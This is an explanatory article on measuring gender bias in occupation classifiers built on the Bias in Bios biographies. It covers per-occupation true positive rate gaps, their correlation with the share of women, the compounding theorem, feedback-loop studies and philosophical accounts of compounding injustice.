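# Does a debiased occupation classifier amplify or reflect base rates? Comparing bias per occupation with the share of women

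## What is the gap per occupation, and why is it compared with the share of women?

An occupation classifier is a program that guesses a person's occupation from a text about them. Recruiters can use one to find candidates, many of whom describe their work on a personal web page but not in a database. These programs learn from examples in which most nurses are women and most surgeons are men. Researchers have found that they often misclassify women in occupations with few women and men in occupations with few men. A hiring tool with this fault could worsen the gender imbalance in a profession.

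Since 2019 researchers have checked for the problem by measuring how much better or worse the classifier recognises women than men in each occupation, then testing whether that difference rises and falls with the occupation's share of women. They repeat the check after *debiasing*, a general name for procedures that reduce the influence of gender on the classifier's guesses. A good result is harder to interpret than it seems, largely because of how the terms are defined.

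The check comes from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which illustrates the task with an invented biography. Its first sentence introduces Nancy Lee as a registered nurse. The rest mentions her degree from Lehigh University and her experience with patient support, diabetes and weight loss surgery. The classifier receives everything except the first sentence and has to pick one of 28 occupations. The right answer is nurse, though a word like "surgery" might well lead the classifier to pick surgeon. The text also contains "she" and "Nancy" unless someone deletes them, and the classifier can use them like any other words.

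### The measurements

Among people of one gender who have a given occupation, the **true positive rate** (TPR) is the fraction whom the classifier assigns to that occupation. If a test set has 200 female nurses and the classifier labels 180 of them as nurses, women's TPR for nursing is 90%. If it labels 40 of 50 male nurses as nurses, men's TPR is 80%.

The **gap** is women's TPR minus men's TPR in one occupation:

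$$\text{Gap}_y = \text{TPR}_{\text{women},\,y} - \text{TPR}_{\text{men},\,y}$$

Here *y* is the occupation. The nursing gap in the example is +10 percentage points. A negative gap means the classifier recognises women less often than men. One of the classifiers in the 2019 study recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons, a gap of −16.5 points.

A TPR counts only people who really do the job, so it appeals to people who worry about hiring. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) give the example of a program that filters CVs, where a TPR gap in favour of men means that the program rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. They suggest that a gap in false positives, where the program lets through too many unsuitable candidates of one gender, might be more forgivable because no suitable candidate directly loses a chance.

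The **share of women**, or base rate, is the fraction of people truly in an occupation who are women. It is usually written π. *Balancing the Scales* (2024) lists 17,236 women and 1,735 men among the nurses in the 2019 dataset, so π for nurses is 17,236 / 18,971, or about 91%.

With 28 occupations there are 28 gaps and 28 shares, and researchers boil them down to two numbers. The **gap correlation** is the Pearson correlation between the gaps and the shares. To compute it, take each occupation's distance from the average gap and its distance from the average share, multiply the two, add up the products, and scale the sum so that the result falls between −1 and 1:

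$$r = \frac{\sum_y (\text{Gap}_y - \overline{\text{Gap}})(\pi_y - \overline{\pi})}{\sqrt{\sum_y (\text{Gap}_y - \overline{\text{Gap}})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_y (\pi_y - \overline{\pi})^2}}$$

A value near 1 means that the gaps rise almost in a straight line with the share of women, while a value near 0 means that the two have little or no linear relationship.

The other number is the **RMS (root mean square) gap**, the square root of the average squared gap. *What's in a Name?* (Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) uses it to score a debiasing method. The researchers preferred it to a plain average because it gives large gaps more weight. Squaring also stops positive and negative gaps from cancelling.

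Two made-up classifiers show why one number will not do the work of the other. Both face the same four occupations.

| Share of women | Gap, classifier A | Gap, classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −15 points | −5 points |
| 40% | −5 points | +15 points |
| 60% | +5 points | −15 points |
| 80% | +15 points | +5 points |
| **RMS gap** | 11.2 points | 11.2 points |
| **Gap correlation** | 1 | 0 |

Both classifiers have the same four gaps in a different order, so their RMS gaps are identical. Classifier A has a gap correlation of 1 because its gap rises by 10 points with every 20-point step in the share of women. For classifier B, the products in the formula are 150, −150, −150 and 150, which add up to 0, so its correlation is 0. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) draws the same distinction, using the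 sum of absolute gaps instead of the RMS gap. The sum measures how differently a model treats the genders, and the correlation relates the model's behaviour to social biases regardless of the size of the gaps. Dividing all of classifier A's gaps by 10, or adding 5 points to each, would leave its correlation at 1.

### The 2019 study

De-Arteaga and colleagues needed many biographies with a known occupation and gender, so they built their own collection. They searched the Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with what looks like a name, followed by "is a" and a job title from the US government's list of occupations. They kept the 28 most frequent titles and merged some variants, so that an economics professor counts as a professor. After searching sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 and removing duplicates, they had 397,340 biographies in English, with a median length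 of 72 tokens (roughly, words).

The dataset has 118,400 biographies of professors but only 1,406 of rappers. Professors make up about 30% of the total, so a program that always guessed "professor" would be right about three times in ten. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), a later study that uses the dataset, reports that 53.7% of the biographies are about men and 46.3% about women.

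De-Arteaga and colleagues infer gender from pronouns. They take "he" or "she" as a likely sign of how the person identifies, because biographies of this kind are typically in the third person and usually written by the subject or someone close to the subject. They acknowledge that using two categories simplifies gender and erases people who fit neither. Almost all later work on the dataset has the same limitation.

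They used 65% of the biographies (258,370) to train the classifiers, 10% (39,635) for validation (tuning and checking along the way), and 25% (99,335) for the final test. Each part has the same mix of occupations. The test set is large because a small one would include hardly anyone of the rarer gender in very lopsided occupations.

A classifier works on numbers, so someone has to decide how to turn a biography into numbers. The team tried three ways, from crude to fairly elaborate:

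- *Bag of words.* Each word in the vocabulary gets a slot, which holds 1 if the word occurs in the biography and 0 if it does not. Word order disappears. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weighs the slots, then scores each occupation against all the others.
- *Word embeddings.* Each word has a ready-made list of numbers, and words with similar uses have similar lists. The biography becomes the average of its words' lists, and the same kind of logistic regression makes the guess.
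- *Deep recurrent neural network.* The network processes the words in sequence, forwards and backwards, and learns which of them deserve most weight for telling occupations apart.

The team trained and tested every version with the gender words in place, and again after *scrubbing*, which means deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms".

### The scatter plot

The central result is a plot with one dot for each occupation, showing the share of women on the horizontal axis and the gap on the vertical axis. With gender words present, the dots run from the lower left to the upper right. The classifier recognises women less often than men in occupations with few women, and more often than men in occupations where women are the majority. The gap correlation was 0.85 for the bag of words, 0.86 for the word embeddings and 0.82 for the neural network. Squaring these correlations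 shows that a straight line through the dots would account for between 67% and 74% of the variation in the gaps. Scrubbing lowered the correlations, but none came near zero.

These values are high for social data, and they have held up with newer models. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the dataset from the 393,423 biographies still available on the web. Before any debiasing, they found gap correlations of 0.894 for a bag of words, 0.896 for word embeddings and 0.883 for BERT, a Google language model that produces a vector for the whole text. Their classifiers named the right occupation for 78% to 81% of people, so the pattern does not depend on the classifier being inaccurate. Orgad and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, directly on the task and measured 0.76. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (2024) also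 reports a positive correlation. These results cover many models but only one collection of biographies, so it is unknown how strong the correlation would be on CVs or on profiles from a networking site.

### Whose share of women?

In most of this work, the share of women on the horizontal axis comes from the dataset. Orgad and Belinkov list the shares for all 28 occupations. Nurses are 91% women, professors 45%, surgeons 15% and rappers 10%. These figures describe people who have a certain kind of biography on the web. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that such people differ from the overall workforce, but think this is unlikely to undermine their findings.

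*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), a study of name-based bias in hiring recommendations, reproduces 2023 US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for several occupations that are also in the dataset.

| Occupation | Women in the dataset | Women in US employment, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90.8% | 87.4% |
| Paralegal | 84.9% | 83.0% |
| Psychologist | 62.1% | 78.4% |
| Journalist | 49.5% | 51.3% |
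| Physician | 49.4% | 45.5% |
| Professor | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| Photographer | 35.7% | 48.5% |
| Surgeon | 14.8% | 20.0% |

The categories do not match perfectly (the official one for professors is "postsecondary teachers", for example), so differences of a point or two mean little. Using the official shares would hardly move most of the dots, but it would shift those for psychologists and photographers to the right by 16 and 13 points. The dataset's own shares are the right ones for testing whether a classifier has absorbed the imbalances in its training data, but they are only a proxy when the claim is about the labour market.

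### Why compare the two at all?

Every classifier makes mistakes, so with 28 occupations some gaps will appear whatever the cause. Comparing the gaps with the share of women tests whether they follow a social pattern. In the example above, classifier B's gaps are as large as classifier A's, but they are unrelated to which gender dominates the occupation. Classifier A favours the majority gender in every occupation, so an employer who used it to find candidates would disproportionately miss women in male-dominated occupations and men in female-dominated ones.

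De-Arteaga and colleagues had this in mind when they chose the TPR. They prove that if the smaller gender also has the lower TPR, its share among the correctly recognised people falls below its share in the occupation, and they call this *compounding* the imbalance. They link it to the idea in political philosophy that people have a general duty to avoid actions that harm others by drawing on earlier injustices and making them worse. But a classifier compounds an injustice only where past discrimination produced the imbalance, and the plot doesn't show whether it did.

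The gaps can still be harmful even if they show no pattern. Women in the 60% occupation lose 15 points of recognition under classifier B, and the equal gain for women in the 40% occupation does little to help them. The correlation detects errors that push occupations further in the direction they already lean, but it does not measure total harm.

### Equal recognition, reflecting and amplifying

Orgad and Belinkov complain that researchers use "gender bias" for many different measurements, each of which amounts to its own definition of the term. For occupation classifiers, "bias" covers at least three separate questions, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

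*Equal recognition* means a gap of zero in every occupation. For example, a female surgeon is as likely as a male surgeon to be classified as a surgeon. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that this is close to "equality of opportunity", a fairness criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016. The criterion applies only to people who truly have the occupation.

A system *reflects* base rates if the gender shares in its output equal them. For example, if 15% of surgeons are women, 15% of the people it labels as surgeons are women. Some would call this neutral, and others a faithful copy of an unfair world. Matching base rates is also hard to do on purpose. *Position* (2026), which argues for closer study of how models change during training, gives the example of an image generator that should show the same share of women in each profession as in US labour statistics. Training it on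 pictures with that share of women is not enough, and no current training method produces the desired result.

A system *amplifies* base rates if the gender shares in its output are further from balance than the baseline shares, in the same direction. For example, surgeons who are 15% women in reality might be 12% women in the output. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring for English language learners, measures amplification as the difference between groups in the model's predictions minus the difference in the labelled data. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) uses the workforce as its baseline and labels an occupation "amplified" when the majority gender's share is higher in the generated images than among real workers. Whether a system counts as amplifying can depend on the baseline. Suppose 40% of the people a system labels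 as photographers are women. That amplifies the male majority relative to the workforce, where 48.5% of photographers are women, but reduces it relative to the dataset, where 35.7% are.

Even if a classifier recognizes women and men equally well, its output may not reflect base rates, because the output also includes people whom the classifier puts in the wrong occupation. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 surgeons, 150 are women, and three classifiers each find 70% of the men.

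| Outcome | Women's TPR | Women labelled surgeon (right + wrong) | Men labelled surgeon (right + wrong) | Women's share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal recognition, reflecting | 70% | 105 + 15 | 595 + 85 | 15.0% |
| Equal recognition, amplifying | 70% | 105 + 5 | 595 + 95 | 13.8% |
| Unequal recognition, reflecting | 60% | 90 + 24 | 595 + 51 | 15.0% |

In the middle row, the gap is zero, but the output still has too few women because nearly all the people wrongly labelled as surgeons are men. In the bottom row, the output has the right share of women, but the classifier correctly labels a smaller share of female surgeons than of male surgeons. Women from other occupations who are wrongly labelled as surgeons make up the difference. An employer who checked only the gender balance of the list would miss this gap.

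### From warning sign to score

In 2019 De-Arteaga and colleagues used the gap correlation to support the claim that occupation classifiers *may* compound existing imbalances, and left the question of how best to prevent this to future work. In 2020 Ravfogel and colleagues computed it before and after applying their own debiasing method, and presented the drop among their results. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a faster and more exact method of the same family, does the same. By 2022 Orgad and Belinkov described the correlation as the standard measure for this task. The RMS gap also came to be used to evaluate debiasing methods, and it is still in use. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) applies it to Meta's Llama models, with a starting value of 28.5 points for Llama 3.1.

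The interpretation of the correlation changed along with its use. Ravfogel and colleagues take the 2019 correlation as a sign that gender influences the true positive rate (TPR). *LEACE* uses it to relate the bias in the model to the bias in the data. Orgad and Belinkov read a strong correlation, positive or negative, as a sign that the model has learned more bias from its training set. None of these readings quite matches the original one about compounding, and none refers to the gender shares of the output, which are needed to tell whether a classifier reflects or amplifies base rates. TPRs alone are not enough to calculate those shares, because they leave out everyone the classifier wrongly assigns to the occupation.

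## When does a gap enlarge an existing imbalance, and why is its size not enough to tell?

TPRs are enough to answer a narrower question: how does the gender mix change among the people the classifier gets right? De-Arteaga and colleagues answer it with a short theorem that is easiest to follow in terms of odds. If 20% of the people in an occupation are women, there is one woman for every four men, so the odds that a randomly chosen member is a woman are 1 to 4, or 0.25. In general, if the share of women is π, the odds are π/(1 − π).

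### The theorem

Start with everyone who truly has the occupation. A fraction π of them are women, and the classifier recognises a fraction of those women equal to women's TPR. Recognised women therefore make up π × TPR(women) of the whole occupation, and recognised men make up (1 − π) × TPR(men). By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, the share of women among the recognised people is

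$$\pi' = \frac{\pi \,\text{TPR}_{\text{women}}}{\pi \,\text{TPR}_{\text{women}} + (1-\pi)\,\text{TPR}_{\text{men}}}$$

The share of men has the same denominator, which cancels when one divides the first share by the second:

$$\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{\text{TPR}_{\text{women}}}{\text{TPR}_{\text{men}}}$$

So the new odds are the old odds times the ratio of women's TPR to men's. If the TPRs are equal, the ratio is 1 and the mix doesn't change. If women's TPR is lower, the ratio is below 1 and women's share falls, whatever it was at the start. If women were already the minority, this fall compounds the imbalance. The same happens to men in nursing if their TPR is lower than women's.

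De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the smaller gender's share shrinks if its TPR is lower than the other gender's. The odds formula shows that the share shrinks only if this condition holds.

The paper's worked example is surgeons. Women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set, and the bag-of-words classifier correctly identifies 54.5% of them, compared with 71% of the men. Out of 1,000 surgeons, it would identify about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men. Women would therefore make up 11.6% of the surgeons it identifies, down from 14.6%. If it identified women at the same rate as men, it would find 104 of them, so the gap accounts for 24 of the women it misses.

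The theorem requires a gap with the right sign in each occupation. A positive correlation does not guarantee this, although De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the two conditions as equivalent. Classifier A in the earlier four-occupation example had gaps of −15, −5, +5 and +15 points. Adding 15 points to each gives 0, 10, 20 and 30. The correlation is still 1, but the classifier no longer compounds the imbalance in either of the occupations where women are the minority. A high correlation makes compounding likely in practice, because real gaps tend to lie on both sides of zero, but confirming it requires checking the individual gaps.

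### How far the share moves

The theorem gives the direction of the change. Its size takes one more step. Write T for the overall TPR, the fraction of all people in the occupation whom the classifier recognises. T is the average of the two TPRs, weighted by the shares of women and men, so women's TPR differs from it by (1 − π) times the gap. Since π′ = π × TPR(women)/T, subtracting π gives

$$\pi' - \pi = \frac{\pi\,(1-\pi)\times \text{Gap}}{T}$$

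For surgeons this is 0.146 × 0.854 × (−0.165) / 0.686, or −0.030, which is the drop of three points from 14.6% to 11.6%.

The gap is only one of the quantities on the right-hand side. In the table below, it stays at −10 points while the others vary.

| Women's TPR / men's TPR | Share of women in the occupation | Share of women among the recognised | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
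| 70% / 80% | 15% | 13.4% | −1.6 | −11% |
| 70% / 80% | 50% | 46.7% | −3.3 | −7% |
| 70% / 80% | 90% | 88.7% | −1.3 | −1% |
| 20% / 30% | 15% | 10.5% | −4.5 | −30% |
| 20% / 30% | 50% | 40.0% | −10.0 | −20% |
| 20% / 30% | 90% | 85.7% | −4.3 | −5% |

The base rate enters through π(1 − π), which is 0.25 in an evenly split occupation, 0.13 when women are 15% and 0.09 when they are 90%. A gap therefore changes the gender mix most when there are about as many women as men. In a very lopsided occupation, one gender so outnumbers the other that a somewhat lower recognition rate for either barely changes the proportions.

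The level of the TPRs matters at least as much. A classifier that finds 70% of the women and 80% of the men in an occupation finds women at seven-eighths the rate of men. With TPRs of 20% and 30%, the gap is still 10 points, but it finds women at only two-thirds the rate of men. If women are 15% of the occupation, their share among the people correctly classified falls almost three times as far below 15% in the second case. Neither the RMS gap nor the gap correlation reflects this, because both use the TPRs only to compute the gap. The classifiers that Ravfogel and colleagues trained named the right occupation for about 80% of people, but professors count heavily in that average, and the rate for a single occupation can be far lower.

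In the 90% rows, the gap works against women, as it does in the rest of the table, but men are the minority. In the first of those rows, men's share rises from 10% of the occupation to 11.3% of the workers the classifier recognises, which is slightly closer to balance. The classifier therefore doesn't compound the imbalance by the 2019 definition, but it still treats women worse. Among 1,000 workers in that occupation, 900 are women, and the gap means that the classifier finds 630 of them instead of 720. In the 15% occupation, the same gap means that it misses 15 more women, so the largest loss of women in the table occurs where the gender balance improves.

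The 50% rows are a special case too. Neither gender is underrepresented, so there is no imbalance to compound, but the gap creates one.

The occupations also rank differently by absolute and relative change. The evenly split occupation changes most in percentage points, but the 15% occupation changes most relative to women's initial share. An employer with a target for the percentage of women on a shortlist would probably watch the points, while someone worried that the few women in a field will become less visible would look at the relative change. The relative change also depends on whether one follows women's share or men's. In the first 90% row, women lose 1% of their share and men gain 13% of theirs. The ratio of the TPRs avoids this problem. It is 0.875 in the first three rows, whatever the base rate, and De-Arteaga and colleagues say that a classifier compounds an imbalance by this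 factor. For surgeons it is 0.77.

### Ten rounds in 2019

A seemingly modest drop in women's share of surgeons, from 14.6% to 11.6%, compounds with repeated filtering. If the surgeons who pass one filter go through a second that treats them the same way, women's share falls to about 9%. De-Arteaga and colleagues worry about this kind of repetition, because who gets a job today affects the gender mix of the occupation tomorrow, and future classifiers may learn from that mix. They connect the problem to the "leaky pipeline", the gradual loss of an underrepresented group from a profession.

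To illustrate it they ran a simulation based on their neural network. The people whom the classifier correctly recognises in one round become the whole candidate pool of the next. The gap also changes as the pool changes. The researchers fitted a straight line to the gaps of the real occupations, so that any share of women has a predicted gap:

$$\text{Gap}_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \pi_t$$

They then computed each share from the previous one for ten rounds, starting from several different imbalances. The imbalance grew in every case.

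The formula that they print for the next share contains what looks like a sign error. Where men's TPR belongs, it has women's TPR *plus* the gap. But they define the gap as women's TPR minus men's, so men's TPR is women's TPR *minus* the gap, and the update should be

$$\pi_{t+1} = \frac{\pi_t\,\text{TPR}_{\text{women}}}{\pi_t\,\text{TPR}_{\text{women}} + (1-\pi_t)\,(\text{TPR}_{\text{women}} - \text{Gap}_t)}$$

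With the surgeon figures, the printed version gives male surgeons a TPR of 54.5 − 16.5 = 38% instead of 71%, and women's share rises from 14.6% to 19.7%. This contradicts both the paper's own theorem and its published curves, in which the imbalances grow. The plus sign is therefore probably a misprint that did not affect the simulation.

The same gap can come from different pairs of TPRs. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a gap of −20 points could mean TPRs of 60% and 80%, or 70% and 90%, and that the resulting share of women would differ. They therefore draw each curve as a band that covers the possibilities.

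The other assumptions are more restrictive. One is that nobody new joins the occupation. If the surgeon TPRs stayed at 54.5% and 71% for ten rounds, without the growth in the gap that the fitted line would add, women's share would fall from 14.6% to 1.2%, but only 28 of the original 1,000 surgeons would remain. The simulation doesn't show this shrinkage because it tracks only shares. Real professions recruit new members, and if newcomers made up half of every new pool and 14.6% of them were women, the share would level off at about 12%.

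Another doubt is that the simulation uses the fitted line to predict how a single occupation's gap would change over time, when the line describes how gaps differ between occupations at one moment. If nobody retrained the classifier, the gap would have no obvious reason to follow the line as the pool changed. The simulation also leaves out human recruiters, who might notice that women were missing or might add their own bias.

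Some of these simplifications make the result too pessimistic, but assuming a steady supply of newcomers makes it too optimistic if women stop applying. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) describes a "sampling feedback loop", in which a group with low admission rates becomes discouraged, applies less and may eventually vanish from the pool. *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement* (2024) analyses a mathematical model in which past selections influence who applies next. Under one selection policy, a group that starts out small enough dwindles towards zero. In other simulations, institutions give the group a larger share of places than its share of applicants, and the pool moves towards the fairness target. This kind of loop can therefore reduce an imbalance or deepen it, depending on how the selectors behave.

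### Language models that learn from their own biographies

Another feedback loop involves the classifier's training data. As language models write more of the text on the web, later models learn from what earlier ones wrote. Researchers already knew that many rounds of this can cause "model collapse", in which rare words and facts gradually disappear from the output. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tested whether gender gaps also grow, and whether they do so before the collapse.

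They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with half a billion parameters, and 27,752 biographies from the 2019 dataset, with equal numbers from each of the 28 occupations. They first trained the model on these human-written texts. Then they had it write synthetic biographies, trained on those, had the resulting model write a new set, and continued this way for five rounds.

The model wrote biographies in two ways. In the *seeded* form, it continued a real biography from its first 30 tokens. In the *few-shot* form, it saw three real biographies from an occupation and wrote a new one. The researchers also trained the model in two ways. In *recursive* training, they kept training the same model from round to round, so any changes could build up. In *iterative* training, they went back to the same starting model each round and used the trained model only to write the next set of texts.

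To measure the gaps, they gave the model real biographies from a test set of about 19,600 and asked it to choose between the true occupation and one fixed alternative. It had to decide between nurse and physician, for example, or between attorney and paralegal. This is a much easier task than picking one of 28 occupations, so the figures are not comparable with those from 2019. Proskurina and colleagues also subtract women's TPR from men's, the reverse of the usual order. That makes no difference to the RMS gap, since squaring removes the sign. (Their main text calls the summary score an average of squared gaps, but the published values are square roots of that average.)

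| RMS gap, in points | After human text | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, seeded | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Recursive, few-shot | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Iterative, seeded | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Iterative, few-shot | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| More human text instead | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |

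The most useful comparison is the bottom row, where further training on the human biographies left the RMS gap between 11 and 13 points. Every round of synthetic text left the gap above its starting value, so the increase comes from the synthetic text, not just from more training. But the seeded iterative figure drops by more than three points in the third round and rises by four in the next, which suggests that differences of a few points between rounds mean little.

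Proskurina and colleagues conclude that the gaps widen before the model gets noticeably worse at other tasks. The strongest support comes from the first round, when the RMS gap rose by about three points or more in all four settings, while scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by less than two points or not at all. The later results are less clear. In the recursive few-shot setting, the RMS gap climbed to 18.8 and then fell almost to its starting value. By then the model scored 24.6% on MMLU, about what random guessing achieves with four options, and its occupation accuracy had dropped from 80% to 72%. A model that guesses at random has no gender gap, so the late fall may be a symptom of collapse.

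A larger RMS gap does not always mean that these models compound existing imbalances more, as the results for individual occupations show. With the sign reversed to women minus men, the gap for nurses grew from +9 to +43 points over five rounds of recursive seeded training, which works against the male minority. For professors, a slight majority of whom are men, it went from −22 to −31. Both changes worsen the imbalance, and Proskurina and colleagues cite them as evidence that the loop strengthens existing associations. But the gap for filmmakers grew from +3 to +29, and only about a third of filmmakers in the dataset are women. That change moves the recognised filmmakers towards balance, yet it adds to the RMS gap in the same way as the change for nurses. For surgeons, a gap of −4 points disappeared.

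The researchers do not report the gap correlation, but it can be calculated from the published gaps and the dataset's shares of women. It barely moved, from about 0.40 after the human text to about 0.35 after five recursive seeded rounds. Meanwhile, the RMS gap grew by almost half, and the proportion of occupations with compounding, where the smaller gender has the lower TPR, rose from about half to about two-thirds. The correlation may have changed so little partly because of the two-option test, which pairs attorneys only with paralegals. The gap for attorneys therefore probably depends on how the two occupations differ in gender mix as well as on the share of women among attorneys.

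The experiment and the 2019 simulation complement each other. The simulation changes the pool of people and uses real biographies, while the experiment changes the model and keeps the same people in the test set. Nobody has combined them by letting a classifier's choices alter both the workforce and the text its successor learns from. The 2026 figures also don't show how far any gender share would move, because Proskurina and colleagues publish the gaps without the two TPRs that the shift formula requires.

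### When is an imbalance an injustice?

"Compounding" has an arithmetical sense and a moral one, which De-Arteaga and colleagues take from the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. Her *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017) starts from a 1969 US court case about a seniority system that kept Black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs. The court objected that the system carried past discrimination into the present. Hellman argues that we have a general duty to avoid doing this, and that this duty explains why some apparently neutral policies wrong the people they disadvantage.

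*Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) sets two conditions for compounding an earlier injustice. A person must make its harm worse, and must do so by using the injustice or its direct effects as a reason for acting. One of Hellman's examples is a life insurer that charges a victim of domestic abuse more because the abuse raises her risk of dying. The insurer's figures are correct, but it adds a financial penalty to the abuse. Hellman concludes that the insurer should not charge her more, but she also holds that other reasons can sometimes outweigh the reason not to compound an injustice.

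*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes a real healthcare algorithm that chose patients for extra care based on the cost of their past treatment. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm was less likely to choose them, which added to the existing imbalance.

An occupation classifier that lowers the score for "surgeon" because a biography contains "she" seems to fit the pattern. It uses gender to predict occupation, and the two are related at least partly because of how people treated women in the past. But the classifier fits the pattern only if past discrimination produced the imbalance, and the theorem cannot establish that. The arithmetic is the same for women in surgery and men in nursing, but it is much easier to argue that women were kept out of surgery than that men were kept out of nursing. An imbalance could also come from free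 choices or bad luck. Hellman suspects that compounding a misfortune may be objectionable too, but limits her argument to injustice.

She also considers how anyone could know the cause. She answers that certainty is unnecessary, because good evidence that injustice caused a correlation gives a person a reason to be careful, and stronger evidence gives a stronger reason. By that standard, the case against a classifier would differ from one occupation to the next, even between two with the same gap and share of women.

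A harder problem is that the injustice and the later harm may affect different people. Hellman's duty is to avoid further harming victims of an injustice in ways that build on it. Much of the harm from discrimination in medical training was to women who never became surgeons, whereas the classifier's errors affect women who did. Many of these surgeons may also have faced discrimination, but the low share of women in the profession is weak evidence that any particular one did.

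The account in Eidelson (2021), *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, avoids this difficulty. Eidelson objects to inequality that follows visible lines such as race and gender, because such patterns feed stereotypes and discourage people from developing their abilities. The objection would be just as strong if the pattern had arisen innocently. Eidelson also expects imperfect predictions to make matters worse than perfect ones would. The best candidates from a disadvantaged group tend to have less in common with other top candidates, so a predictive system will miss more of them. In TPR terms, this is a negative gap for the smaller group. The account fits the 2019 theorem rather well, since both are about the pattern, but the objection then depends on whether the classifier worsens that pattern, so it would not apply to a gap that moves an occupation towards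 balance.

Both accounts are meant to explain what is wrong with even accurate predictions. A female surgeon whom the classifier labels a nurse has a simpler complaint, because the label is false. Lazar and Stone's view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, starts from this kind of error. They hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening everyone else. They think past injustice makes the unfairness worse but is not necessary for it.

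In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen of Aarhus University doubts that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. He thinks a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off explains the same intuitions better. Under that duty, it matters how badly off a person is and whether this is unjust, but not whether the classifier's reasons stem from the injustice. The female nurses a classifier misses in an occupation that is 90% women could then have as strong a complaint as the female surgeons it misses, even though missing the nurses makes their profession look more balanced.

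## Why do the gaps follow the share of women at all?

A biography that mentions a hospital, a medical school and years of practice could describe a physician or a surgeon. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that their classifier may use gender to distinguish between similar occupations with different gender mixes. If most surgeons in the training data are men, the word "she" makes surgeon a slightly worse guess, and a classifier that has to choose one answer will sometimes switch to physician.

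Even a classifier that reasoned perfectly from the evidence would produce gaps that follow the share of women. A worked example shows how large those gaps would be.

### An ideal classifier

Imagine 2,200 doctors, split as follows.

| | Surgeons | Physicians | Odds of being a surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 100 | 600 | 1 to 6 |
| Men | 500 | 1,000 | 1 to 2 |

The classifier has these numbers, each person's gender and the rest of the biography. The evidence in the rest of the biography can be summarized by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely such a text is if the person is a surgeon than if the person is a physician. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading the text are the odds in the table times the likelihood ratio. The classifier predicts "surgeon" when the resulting odds are better than even. That requires a likelihood ratio above 2 for a man and above 6 for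 a woman, so the evidence in a woman's biography has to be three times as strong.

The share of surgeons who pass depends on how informative the biographies are. Suppose the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio follows a bell curve with a mean of +2 for surgeons and −2 for physicians, and a standard deviation of 2 for both. The curves are the same for women and men, so female surgeons' biographies are as surgeon-like as male surgeons'. On this scale, the thresholds are 1.79 for women and 0.69 for men. About 54.1% of female surgeons and 74.3% of male surgeons pass, a gap of −20 points.

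| | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 100 | 500 | 16.7% |
| Surgeons labelled surgeon | 54.1 | 371.6 | 12.7% |
| Physicians labelled surgeon | 17.4 | 89.1 | 16.3% |
| Everyone labelled surgeon | 71.5 | 460.7 | 13.4% |
| Sum of the probabilities of "surgeon" | 100 | 500 | 16.7% |

The classifier both compounds and amplifies the imbalance. Women's share falls from 16.7% to 12.7% among the surgeons it classifies correctly, and to 13.4% among everyone it labels a surgeon.

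For physicians the gap has the opposite sign. The classifier recognises 97.1% of the women and 91.1% of the men, a gap of +6 points, even though women are a minority of the physicians too (37.5%). The gap depends on how an occupation's share of women compares with the shares in the occupations that the classifier confuses it with. An occupation with very few women is usually confused with occupations that have more, so gaps should generally rise with the share of women, but there is no reason for them to change sign at exactly 50%.

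Economists call this *statistical discrimination*, the use of a trait such as gender to pursue a goal that is not itself prejudiced. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of car insurers that charge men more because men have more accidents. Using gender helps the classifier only slightly. Without it, the classifier would apply one threshold to everyone, a likelihood ratio of 2.67, and would recognise 69.5% of the surgeons of each gender. It would label 1,908 of the 2,200 doctors correctly instead of 1,919. But training rewards accuracy, so even a gain of half a percentage point favours using gender.

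### Accurate probabilities, lopsided answers

The bottom row of the table uses the probability the classifier assigns to each person, before it turns these probabilities into answers. The probabilities are accurate. For example, among the women given a 40% chance of being surgeons, 40% are surgeons. Adding up the probabilities for all 700 women therefore gives 100 expected surgeons, and doing the same for the men gives 500, so women make up 16.7% of the expected surgeons.

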